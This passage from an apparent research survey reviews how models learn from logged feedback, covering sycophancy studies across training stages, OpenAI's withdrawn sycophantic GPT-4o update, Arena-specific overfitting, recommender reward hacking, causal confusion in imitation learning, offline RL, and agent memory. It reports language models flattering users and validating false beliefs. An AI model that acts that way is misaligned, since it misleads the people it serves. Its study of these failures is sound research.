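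| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

By the end of supervised fine-tuning, every score was already at least 92% of its level after preference training. Preference training raised four of the nine scores, by an average of 4.2 points, lowered four and left one unchanged. One of the largest late increases, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on opinions, came from a final training stage that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems.

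The 92% figure sometimes understates the effect of preference training, because a model with no tendency to agree would still score 50% on the Perez test. Measured from that 50% baseline, Tülu 3 had reached 83% of its later level before preference training. Preference training supplied 7.2 of the 19.9 points it gained after pretraining. But in most of the nine cases in the table, the model was about as sycophantic before preference training as after it, which supports the main finding.

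The tests also give conflicting results. Preference training lowered Tülu 3's score by 5.8 points on SycEval but raised it by 7.2 on the Perez test. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five approaches to measuring sycophancy and found no study in their review that measured how people perceive it. The term may refer to different behaviours in different papers.

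Yang and colleagues also examined the training data. They averaged the difference between a model's internal values when it gave the answer that matched a user's opinion and when it gave the opposite answer. This average defines a direction, and they measured how far each training example pushed the model along it. Examples from supervised fine-tuning and preference training pushed the model about equally far on average. But supervised fine-tuning used 7 to 43 times as many examples, and the four highest-scoring datasets in each family came from that stage.

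The number of examples is a poor guide to their effect, though. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) asked OLMo 3 7B to choose a sauce. It picked pesto 5% of the time after pretraining, 27% after supervised fine-tuning and 67% after DPO. DPO shifted the choice more than fine-tuning did, with far less data. The preference data hardly mentions such choices. In a search of 260,000 pairs for brand names, the preferred replies named the favoured brand three times and the rejected ones once. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophancy can also pass to a model indirectly, through preference pairs with neutral content. A search for overtly agreeable examples could miss such an influence.

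### Whether the proof and the checkpoint study conflict

The theorem gives the condition under which preference training increases agreement, and it is compatible with all nine results in the table. In Shapira and colleagues' tests, rewards favoured correction on most questions. Their formula also requires a model that already agrees some of the time, and the earlier training stages evidently produce one.

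A model would contradict the theorem if it became less sycophantic even though its reward favoured agreement on the requests in the test. Yang and colleagues report something close to this. In all three families, the preferred replies scored higher on the sycophancy direction than the rejected ones, yet several sycophancy test scores fell. But their averages cover every kind of request, including many that contain no false belief, so they don't measure the quantity in the theorem.

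The checkpoint study is also weak evidence about human reactions, because models supplied the preferences in at least two of the three families, as *How Language Models Learn Taste* describes. In half of OLMo 3's pairs, a language model chose the better reply. In the other half, the preferred reply came from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model. For Tülu 3, GPT-4o rated replies from a pool of 22 models. Neither dataset records how users responded to a chatbot.

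Human preferences may have entered earlier, through the supervised fine-tuning data. Yang and colleagues note that much of this data was written by advanced models that had already gone through preference training. If human raters made those models sycophantic, fine-tuning could pass the sycophancy on. As a first check, Yang and colleagues scored one dataset of human preferences and found that it ranked below both the fine-tuning data and the preference data in every family. This is some evidence against human raters as the source, but one dataset is not conclusive. A better experiment would train one copy of an early model on human choices between replies and another copy on model choices between the same replies, then compare their sycophancy.

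### Preferences, rubrics and user profiles

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined human choices directly and separated justified agreement from sycophancy, since a model should agree with a user who is right. A language model judged the validity of the user's claim and rated each reply on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It matched the majority human label on 92% of 299 test items.

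They applied it to three datasets. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose replies as if they had written the requests. In Chatbot Arena, a public website, users compared two replies to their own questions. Community Alignment drew annotators from five countries to study differences in values. The preferred reply was the more agreeable one slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. Ties were the most common result in all three.

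Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often concentrated where agreement is appropriate. On valid factual claims, people favoured the more agreeable reply by 14.5, 14.2 and 4.1 points in the three datasets. But on invalid claims about morals or relationships, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The theorem depends on preferences in cases like these, where the user is wrong, so a small average margin across a whole dataset is only limited reassurance.

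Shapira and colleagues suspect that raters who wrote the request themselves will favour agreement more, because they share the mistaken belief in it. The figures for moral claims fit this conjecture, since Arena voters judge replies to their own questions. But the three groups differ in many other ways, and across all claims the margin was larger in HH-RLHF than in Chatbot Arena. If the conjecture is right, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would be an especially risky signal, because they always come from the person who asked.

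Bhattacharjee and colleagues then replaced the human judge with a language model that followed written criteria. They selected 20 values, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make a judge reward sycophancy. For each value, they trained one copy of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with criteria that emphasised the value, and another with criteria that favoured its opposite. The criteria for supportiveness, for example, penalised replies that "challenge the user's position". After 1,000 training steps, the copies trained to favour the values agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for the copies trained to favour the opposites. The rate was higher in the first set of copies for all 20 values.

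The gap grew steadily from 0.34 points at step 10 to 2.95 points, which is evidence of amplification. Its size is weak evidence about ordinary training, because the researchers picked values likely to produce it. With 20 random values, some gaps were positive and others negative. Training with a neutral judge gave 37.89%, so emphasising the selected values added only about two points.

A user's history can also affect a model without training, because many assistants place a profile of the user before the request. In tests of 14 models, a one-paragraph profile that matched the user raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, and a long conversation about maths, science and coding lowered the rate by 1.45 points, so the length of the added text doesn't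 explain the effect. When such a conversation came between the matching profile and the request, the rate was only 2.42 points above the baseline.

The profiles and requests were synthetic, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote the requests to elicit agreement from the models. The results so far show how sensitive the models are, but not how often personalised assistants mislead real users. Developers who find that an assistant has become more agreeable should still check what information it receives about the user before blaming its training data.

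### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

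The GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory and fresher data. One of the changes added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT users as a new reward. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It adds that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and so probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI emphasised that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

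OpenAI's offline evaluations before release looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. In a small live trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive signals from users.

The trial was a policy-shift test in one respect, since people reacted to the new model's own replies. But its measures were thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which are similar to the reward that OpenAI suspects. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, more flattery will raise both the reward and the trial's results. To detect this, a company needs a measure that doesn't depend on immediate approval, such as whether the model corrects a user's factual mistake.

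One incident can show that such a failure is possible, and that a model can pass a large company's tests and please its trial users while behaving in a way the company's own guidelines discourage. But we can't tell from it how much of the change came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because OpenAI altered several things at once and gives no measurements of sycophancy with and without each change. OpenAI also calls its account an early assessment. Training two models that differ only in whether they use the ratings would give a clearer answer. Live tests could then compare how people respond to each model.

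### Training on Chatbot Arena data

Chatbot Arena ranks models by its users' votes, which gives developers a reason to train on its data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* tested what developers might gain from this. The researchers fine-tuned three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, taking 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples from Arena battles and the rest from a general mixture. They compared the copies' replies with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts written by Arena users.

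| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly. The paper concludes that the gains are highly specific to the Arena. LMArena, which runs the site, objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that a language model judged the ArenaHard replies, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would gain as much with human voters. This is a fair objection to any claim about the live ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* cites a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the human rankings, but a correlation across existing models might not hold for one trained on Arena data.

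MMLU is also a poor test of the paper's conclusion. Examples of conversation teach a model how to answer requests, but are unlikely to add much to its knowledge of law or chemistry. The model might have improved at conversation in general. Testing it on requests from people who don't use the Arena would show whether it had, but the experiment didn't do this.

At least part of the gain is probably specific to the Arena. About 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025, so memorising old prompts would help with new ones. The site also limits the length of prompts, and its users lean towards developers. One sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. The share of prompts in English fell from over 80% to nearly 50% between April 2023 and January 2025, so a model fitted closely to one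 period's prompts could later lose some of its advantage even on the Arena.

### Rewards from a recommender

A reward model can learn from people's behaviour instead of their explicit judgements. In *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) first fine-tuned a small language model to predict a customer's next purchase on Amazon. They then let it recommend items, scored each item with SASRec, a sequence-based recommender trained on shopping logs, and trained the language model to earn higher scores. SASRec did not change during this training.

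On the Beauty dataset, the number of different items the language model ranked first across 15,750 customers fell from 1,317 to 837, while its top-ten hit rate barely changed. The results below are for the version that used semantic IDs.

| Reward | Beauty: different top items | Beauty: hit rate | Sports: different top items | Sports: hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 1,317 | 0.0851 | 840 | 0.0473 |
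| Random numbers | 1,313 | 0.0849 | 840 | 0.0476 |
| SASRec score | 837 | 0.0843 | 169 | 0.0418 |
| Item's average score only | 32 | 0.0318 | 15 | 0.0306 |
| Score minus item's average | 1,830 | 0.0813 | 699 | 0.0433 |
| Same, rescaled for each item | 1,915 | 0.0818 | 1,652 | 0.0464 |

The reward model's own recommendations were not narrow. When SASRec ranked the Beauty catalogue directly, it put 3,407 different items first. To find out where the variety went, Li and colleagues split each score into two parts:

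score for this customer and item = item's average over all customers + this customer's difference from the average

Training on the averages alone left 32 top items, while training on the differences alone left 1,830, so the averages contributed to the collapse. The formula for preference training suggests why. It multiplies each item's probability by e^(βr), where r is the reward. An item with a high average earns extra reward for every customer, so it moves up everyone's list.

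Among customers who went on to buy an item of middling popularity, hits fell by about 9–56% across the four combinations of dataset and type of ID. The overall hit rate on Beauty stayed steady, so other customers' gains must have offset these losses. On Sports with semantic IDs, gains did not offset the losses, and the overall hit rate fell by 12%. On Sports with a separate token for each item, the overall hit rate rose slightly, while the number of top items fell from 463 to 168.

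Subtracting the averages restored variety but lowered the hit rate on Beauty from 0.0843 to 0.0813. The test data came from the same log as the training data, so the test can't show whether customers would have been better off with the more varied recommendations. An item's average may be high because people like it or because Amazon showed it often, and subtracting the average removes both effects. The experiment shows that developers have to test the trained recommender itself, since a reward model that personalises well can still produce a recommender that recommends the same items to many people.

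### Learning from users' conversations

Jin and colleagues provide the main positive case. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on requests and follow-up messages from WildChat, using two methods. In the first, the model rewrote a reply after reading the user's complaint or clarification, and they trained it to prefer the rewrite. In the second, the model wrote 64 replies to a request, and a reward model ranked them using a short description of the user's tastes drawn from earlier conversations. They then trained the model to prefer the highest-ranked reply to the lowest.

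The most important comparisons are with the controls, in which one copy of the model rewrote its replies without seeing the feedback and another used the same reward model without the description of the user. The first test in the table uses later conversations from 100 WildChat users, with a language model imitating each user's judgement. AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard use other people's requests, and the AlpacaEval figures are corrected for reply length.

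| Training | WildChat users | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Rewrites without feedback | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewrites with feedback | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Reward without user description | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Reward with user description | 51.3 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

Jin and colleagues tested both methods beyond their own users, and both greatly improved on the original model, but almost all of that improvement also appeared in the controls. Compared with the controls, users' feedback added 5.7 points on WildChat, 0.5 on AlpacaEval and 1.2 on Arena-Hard. The description of the user added 3.4 points on WildChat, 0.9 on AlpacaEval and nothing on Arena-Hard. Learning from particular users' reactions helped mainly with users of the same service, as one would expect of personal tastes, and did no visible harm elsewhere.

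Without the correction for length, the same additions look much larger on AlpacaEval, at 7.5 and 10.1 points. Longer replies probably account for most of the difference.

Human judges broadly agreed with the simulated users. Ten participants each judged 50 replies and preferred the two trained models to the original in 72.6% and 74.0% of cases. They did not compare the trained models with the controls, so their judgments don't show how much of the improvement came from users' reactions either.

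The unfiltered reactions were not much use. When Jin and colleagues kept every rewrite, the model gained only 2.5 points on the WildChat test. When they used a reward model to discard poor rewrites and unsuitable requests, it gained 23.4. Much of the judgement about quality therefore came from the reward model. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) also found feedback from WildChat unreliable. In that study, a strong model wrote new replies with and without the user's feedback, and a reward model scored them. The replies that used the feedback won only 44% of the time when the scoring took the feedback into account, and 9% when it did not.

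Training on conversations from 1,268 people gave better results on the WildChat test than training on about the same amount of data from ten people. This fits the general pattern that a model learns the habits of the people whose reactions it is trained on, and it gives developers a reason to limit how much data comes from their most active users.

Jin and colleagues also report that average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. The feedback in that experiment came from a program rather than from WildChat. The program imitated users who pointed to the first wrong step in a solution, which human annotators had already marked. Real users make mistakes and sometimes object to correct answers. None of the tests measured whether the trained models had become more likely to agree with a user who was wrong.

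## Agents trained on logged behaviour or on their own past

Driving software, robots and game-playing programs also learn from logs, but their logs record sequences of actions and results. Each action changes the situation the agent faces next. An agent that acts slightly differently from whoever produced the log can soon reach situations that the log barely covers, even if nothing else has changed.

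Imitation learning trains a model to copy the actions that an expert took in recorded situations. Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed log of actions and rewards to find behaviour that would earn more reward, without trying any actions during training.

### The brake light

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the main danger of imitation with two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the road and the dashboard, while the other sees the same pictures with the dashboard covered. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. Both networks fit the recordings well, but only the one that can't see the dashboard drives well. The other has learned to brake when the light is on.

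Suppose a recording of 1,000 frames contains five stretches of braking, each 20 frames long, and the brake light lags one frame behind the brake. A network that brakes whenever the light is on will be wrong in the first frame of each stretch and in the frame after it ends. That is ten errors, so the network will match the driver 99% of the time, on held-out recordings as well as in training. When the network drives the car itself, it will never brake, because the light comes on only after the brake is applied.

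The light predicts braking because the hazard that made the driver brake a moment ago is usually still there. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats the hazard as a hidden common cause of the light and the braking. In the terms used for clicks, the driver is the logging policy and the network has learned that policy's effects. An ordinary test on the same log would hardly reveal this, but an analyst who scored only the frames where the driver starts or stops braking would find that the network gets every one wrong.

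A car's recent movements can mislead a network in the same way, since a car that has been slowing down is probably still braking. De Haan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Wang and others, who trained networks to drive in the realistic world of the video game *GTA V*, with and without the car's past positions:

| Input | Prediction error on held-out driving | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
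|---|---|---|---|---|
| With past positions | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without past positions | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The network with more information predicted the expert's actions better but drove worse. The collision counts have wide margins of error, but the network did worse on all three driving measures. Wang and others did not test why this happened, so de Haan and colleagues ran a controlled version, adding the expert's previous action to the inputs of five simple control tasks and video games. In Pong, the network that saw the previous action predicted held-out moves better but earned lower rewards. Across the tasks, networks that saw the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to match those that did not, or never matched them.

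A few trials can resolve the ambiguity. De Haan and colleagues train one network that can ignore any chosen subset of its inputs, so it can drive with or without the brake light. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ subsets, usually too many to test them all. They run the network with some of the subsets, record each run's total reward, and fit a formula that gives each input its own weight. Later runs favour subsets that score highly under the formula. In the driving example, two runs might be enough, one using the light and one ignoring it.

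This method found the true causes of the expert's actions within tens of runs on MountainCar, where a car has to climb out of a valley, and Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. A rival method needed about 1,500 runs to do as well on Hopper. The researchers also tried asking the expert what to do in situations where outputs differed most between versions of the network. This helped on MountainCar and Hopper but not on the video games.

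These tasks were simple, and the researchers had planted the misleading input themselves. The method also needs each input to describe only one thing. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's inputs together, the reward after 30 trial runs fell from −137 to −145. Some trial runs would also use a version of the network that ignores pedestrians, so nobody could safely carry them out on a public road.

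### Values for actions that nobody tried

Offline reinforcement learning has a different weakness. Many methods learn a value Q(s, a), which is the total reward the agent can expect after taking action a in situation s. If the log shows that the action earned a reward r and led to situation s′, training moves Q(s, a) towards

r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

where γ is a number below 1 that discounts later rewards. The log supplies r and s′. But the highest value may belong to an action that nobody took in s′, and the network can only guess what that action is worth. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call the resulting mistake extrapolation error.

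Suppose a robot can turn left and earn 4, or turn right into a room with eleven buttons. In the log, robots in that room always pressed the green button, which earns 3. The other ten earn nothing, but the log doesn't show this. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, turning right is worth at best 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so the robot should turn left.

Suppose the network's guesses for the ten untried buttons are independent and normally distributed around the true value of 0, with a standard deviation of 3. The highest of the ten guesses averages about 4.6. At that level, turning right seems to be worth 0.9 × 4.6 = 4.14, which is more than 4. In about half of all training runs, the robot will turn right, press the most overvalued button and earn nothing.

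The bias comes from taking the highest of several unbiased guesses. It spreads backwards through training, because an inflated value for the room also inflates the value of every action that leads there. A robot that could practise would press the button, get nothing and correct its estimate. An offline robot can't make that correction, and a longer log from the same robots would only contain more presses of the green button. This is a failure of overlap, and maximisation makes it worse by steering the agent towards actions the log doesn't cover.

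Fujimoto and colleagues list two further causes. The log may have too few records of an action whose results vary by chance. Training also gives most weight to the actions the old policy took most often, so the estimates can be poor for actions the new policy prefers.

In their most revealing experiment, they trained two agents side by side on Hopper. One agent acted in the simulation, and both learned from the resulting data with the same algorithm. The agent that didn't act did much worse in every trial. Since the algorithm and the data were the same, the remaining explanation is that only the other agent could test its own mistakes. In another experiment, an agent trained on a million steps of an expert's behaviour soon abandoned the expert's actions for others that it overvalued. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found a similar weakness on Atari games,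 where the algorithms then in use did worse than the policy that had collected the data.

### Staying close to the log

The usual response is to make the agent conservative. Fujimoto and colleagues train a separate network to propose actions like those in the log. The agent adjusts these slightly and picks the one with the highest estimated value. In the room with the buttons, it would consider only the green one, value turning right at 2.7, and correctly turn left. They prove that, in environments with a finite number of situations and no randomness, a strict version of this rule does at least as well as the logging policy from any situation in the log. In their experiments, the practical version matched or beat the logging policy on every task, although plain imitation did better when that policy was an expert. Other conservative methods, called pessimistic, deliberately underestimate the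 value of unfamiliar actions.

This caution also prevents the agent from discovering anything much better than what the log contains. If one of the ten untried buttons earned 20, a strictly conservative robot would never press it. *Doubly Mild Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this objection to methods that learn only from logged actions, especially when there are many possible actions and the log lacks the best ones.

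Caution also does not ensure that an agent can handle a new environment. *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta, You and colleagues, 2024) introduced the first benchmark for this. An earlier version, *A Study of Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describes the design. Agents learned from recordings of a limited number of levels in Procgen, a set of 2D video games, or instructions in WebShop, a simulated online shop. They then faced new levels or instructions. Offline methods did worse on these than agents that had learned by acting. Researchers still use such tests. For example, *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) trains agents on a million recorded steps per game from 200 Procgen levels and tests them on other levels.

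*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park et al., 2024) finds that offline agents often fall short because they act badly in unfamiliar situations, even if they act accurately in familiar ones. This suggests why logs from a worse policy can help if they cover more situations. As with search engines, a good logging policy doesn't necessarily produce the most useful log.

### Where the caution falls

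According to *Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026), the amount of pessimism may matter less than how it varies across situations. If two situations call for the same action but the old policy visited one of them more often, a pessimistic method can give them different values. The agent then learns a difference between them that exists only in the log.

They tested this on a simulated arm with two joints, whose hand has to reach the centre of a circle. The shoulder sits at one of four points on the circle during training and can sit anywhere on it during testing. The researchers trained networks directly on values they had lowered by a chosen amount, either equally for all four positions or unevenly. A perfect return is about 1. With a maximum reduction of 1, both networks performed perfectly at the training positions, but at new positions the network trained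 on evenly lowered values scored 0.99 and the other scored 0.68. With a maximum reduction of 10, the scores at new positions were 0.99 and 0.23, but the second network was also failing at the training positions, so its low score isn't purely a failure to generalise.

Weltevrede and colleagues also prove that infinitely wide networks can perform perfectly at new positions with any amount of pessimism, as long as the best action keeps a large enough lead over the others.

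In real offline learning, the log determines where the values fall. The researchers therefore trained a standard offline method on recordings from a single shoulder position and tried two ways of teaching it that rotating the scene makes no difference. One adds copies of the recordings rotated by 90°, 180° and 270°. The other penalises the network when its outputs for the original and rotated scenes differ. These are the average returns at test time:

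| Quality of the recorded behaviour | No correction | Rotated copies | Penalty for differing outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0.49 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Mixed | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.96 |
| Poor | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

The gains are large, but they come from one simple task and from knowledge that the log doesn't contain. Rotating the table obviously doesn't change how the arm should move, but it is much harder to say in advance which two videos a viewer would like equally.

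### Robots that follow the camera

Even very large robot logs can leave such gaps. Open X-Embodiment contains over a million recorded episodes from datasets that different groups made with their own robots, rooms and cameras. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined 27 of these datasets and found little variety within each and little overlap between them. In a simulator, they told three models trained on the collection to put a spoon on a towel. All three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can instead, a task that appears in only one of the datasets.

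If each dataset has its own camera angle and its own tasks, a model can use the angle to guess the task and ignore the instruction. For two datasets that share neither angles nor tasks, Xing and colleagues measure the strength of this link as

4 / (C + 4)

The link between angle and task is 1 when the angle fully determines the task and 0 when the two are unrelated. C is the total variety of angles and tasks within each dataset, summed over the datasets and measured in bits, where a single option counts as 0 bits and four equally common options count as 2. With one angle and one task per dataset, C is 0 and the link is 1. With four of each, C is 8 and the link falls to one third. However varied the datasets are, the angle still reveals which dataset an image belongs to, and only sharing angles or tasks between datasets can remove that clue.

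The researchers tested three models on a simulated arm. In training, they paired each of two groups of object positions with its own range of camera angles, and in testing they swapped the pairs. More variety within the groups, or less distance between them, generally took the models from complete failure to some success. The exception was a model without language instructions, which did not benefit from more varied object positions. But raising the number of camera angles from two to ten, with a separate angle for each task, cut one model's success rate to zero, because each angle now identified a task.

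On a real robot arm, Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0, a model already trained on large robot datasets, with one instruction filmed from each of two angles. They then tested it with the angles swapped:

| Training data | Success rate | Reliance on the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Plus a third object filmed from both angles | 0.75 | 0 |
| Plus artificial images from the other angle | 0.55 | 0.15 |

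The third object connects two otherwise separate groups of records, as a document does when a search engine has shown it in two positions. It also gave the robot extra practice, which might explain some of the gain. But the artificial images also helped, and they contain no new movements, so practice is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The experiments clearly show that this kind of shortcut can form and that connecting the data weakens it. They provide weaker evidence about the full collection, where Xing and colleagues have not identified which shortcuts the models use.

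### Agents that copy their own past

An agent built on a language model can also learn from a log without training. It stores its past tasks, looks up similar ones when a new task arrives, and includes them in its prompt as examples. The agent is then its own logging policy, so its mistakes can become examples for later tasks.

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied this in three agents, which answered questions about health records, planned a car's path, and identified attacks on a network. Most of the tests used GPT-4o-mini. The agents began with 100 to 180 stored examples, and the researchers varied which of their later attempts they kept. The table gives success rates:

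| Attempts added to memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.89% | 40.53% | 60.25% |
| All | 13.04% | 32.48% | 60.00% |
| Those approved by a language model | 31.35% | 37.03% | 60.67% |
| Those that passed a check against the correct answer | 38.86% | 50.94% | 63.33% |

The agents did worse when they kept everything in memory than when they kept nothing, and the difference was clear for two of them. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to what they call experience-following, meaning that the more closely a stored task resembles the current one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output. This helps when the stored output is right, but when it is wrong, the agent repeats the error, and a memory that keeps everything then stores it again.

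A correlation between inputs and outputs wouldn't prove this, since similar tasks often have similar answers. But in the driving test, the researchers also kept the same retrieved examples but replaced the agent's stored paths with correct ones. Performance improved immediately, and the gap widened over time for the agent that stored everything, as one would expect if errors were accumulating.

The best results depend on a check that uses the correct answers, which stands in for a careful human reviewer. With this check, deleting stored examples that had led to poor results raised success on network attacks from 63.33% to 67.67%. When a language model did the judging instead, deletion lowered success from 60.67% to 53.08%.

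An agent that copies a correct past attempt can still make a mistake if the context has changed slightly, according to *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory. The survey describes systems that extract general lessons instead. These lessons can also be wrong, and *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes how a faulty rule may return after it is deleted. The log still contains the actions the agent took while following the rule, and the agent later infers the same rule from them.

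They compared several kinds of memory on text simulations of household tasks, science experiments and online shopping, using three language models. After ten rounds of practice, agents that stored only records of their attempts succeeded on 53.5% of new tasks on average, compared with 49.0% for agents that stored only inferred rules and 49.3% for agents that stored both. The best design, which reached 59.9%, stored only the records, wrote new guidance for a task when past results suggested that this would help, and then discarded the guidance.

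The title overstates the case against memory, since a standard agent with no memory of earlier tasks averaged only 40.6% across the same tests. The clearest evidence against storing rules comes from comparing two versions of the best design, one that kept its guidance for later use and one that discarded it. The version that discarded it had higher success in all four settings tested, by 3.3 to 28.0 points, with the larger gains for the weaker model. It is less certain that errors passed from old rules to new ones, because Wang and colleagues found only associations between them.

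### Experience that goes unused

Agents can also fail by learning too little from their history. In *Benchmarking In-context Experiential Learning Through Repeated Product Recommendations*, Yang, Yen and colleagues (2025) had language models act as sales assistants for simulated customers. In the main test, an assistant served the same customer ten times, recommending a different type of product each time. It could ask questions before each recommendation, received written feedback afterwards, and had access to all the earlier conversations. Like the inductive bias probe, the test measures whether a model carries a hidden structure, here the customer's tastes, from one small task to the next.

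The assistants ran on GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. All did better than simple baselines such as random choice, but none improved from one conversation to the next. The number of questions they asked stayed about the same or fell in later conversations. In a separate test, the older GPT-4o seemed to grow more confident by the tenth conversation, although its recommendations were no better.

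Yang and colleagues tested whether the conversations had simply contained nothing worth carrying over. They ran each conversation five times with GPT-5.4, kept one in which the assistant had asked revealing questions, and used it as the history for the next. In the ten sequences they built this way, recommendations improved over time and the assistant needed fewer questions. Picking the best of five runs doesn't easily explain this steady progress, because it would tend to improve every conversation, including the first. Useful information was available, but the assistants didn't collect and use it on their own.

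Language models generated both the customers' answers and their tastes, so the benchmark can't show how well these assistants would serve real shoppers. Newer models may also do better. The result doesn't contradict the evidence that agents copy their past too closely, because copying requires a similar earlier task. If a customer wanted hair gel last time and wants almonds today, the assistant has no earlier answer to copy. It has to work out what kind of person she is from the first conversation and choose almonds accordingly.

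## Field experiments on live platforms

Companies usually decide whether to launch a new recommender by running an A/B test, which randomly assigns some users to the new system and leaves the rest on the old one. The test records how people respond to what the new system shows them, so the evaluation doesn't have to rely on biased logs. But most platforms train both systems on one shared log, and the old system usually produces most of it. Each system then learns partly from what the other showed, so the test doesn't measure how either would perform alone.

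### How a shared log distorts the test

Suppose the operator of the two-article news page tests a new system that reverses the order of the articles on one page in ten. Both the old and new systems use models that account for position. Running alone, the old system would have no data on B in the top position, so it would keep A first and get 0.35 clicks per page. The new system would learn from its reversed pages that B is better. It would then put B first on nine pages in ten, getting 0.40 clicks per page on those and 0.35 on the tenth, an average of 0.395.

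If the two systems share a log, the old one also learns from the reversed pages. It then puts B first on every page and gets 0.40 clicks per page. In the A/B test, the new system appears to be 0.005 clicks per page worse, although switching every reader to it would add 0.045.

Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, prove more generally that a test can favour the worse algorithm when the two algorithms share data. A greedy algorithm always picks the option with the best record so far. When it runs alone, its regret, the total reward lost by not always choosing the best option, grows in proportion to time. When it shares data with an algorithm that explores, its regret stays below a constant, because the other algorithm does the exploring. The test then favours the greedy algorithm, even though the exploring algorithm is better when each runs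 alone. But if the worse algorithm is worse because it explores too much, sharing data doesn't change which one wins.

They suggest gradually giving the apparent winner more traffic. If overall performance falls, the test has probably picked the wrong system. On the news page, this drop would come late, when the new system had too little traffic for the old one to learn much from its reversed pages.

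There is some evidence of such leakage on a real platform. In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) analysed a test that promoted recently published content in some countries and not in others. Countries without the promotion watched more of this content during the test if their viewing had overlapped more with that of the promoted countries, as one would expect if the shared model had learned from the promoted countries' data which new items people liked. But the analysis compares countries before and during the test, and Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't fully rigorous. Countries with similar tastes might also have taken up the same new content for other reasons.

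Sharing logs can also make the old system look worse than it is. *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) simulates a test in which the new model uses two facts about each user and the old model uses only one. Because the new model's choices depend on a fact missing from the old model's inputs, training on the resulting clicks biases the old model, and it starts choosing worse items. Its click rate stays lower for as long as the test runs. Keeping separate logs for each model prevents this.

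### The gap between a test and a launch

Zheng and Zhao, who work at the games platform Roblox, give the problem a general definition. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, define the bias when a share ρ of users gets the new system as

Bias(ρ) = τ_exp(ρ) − τ*

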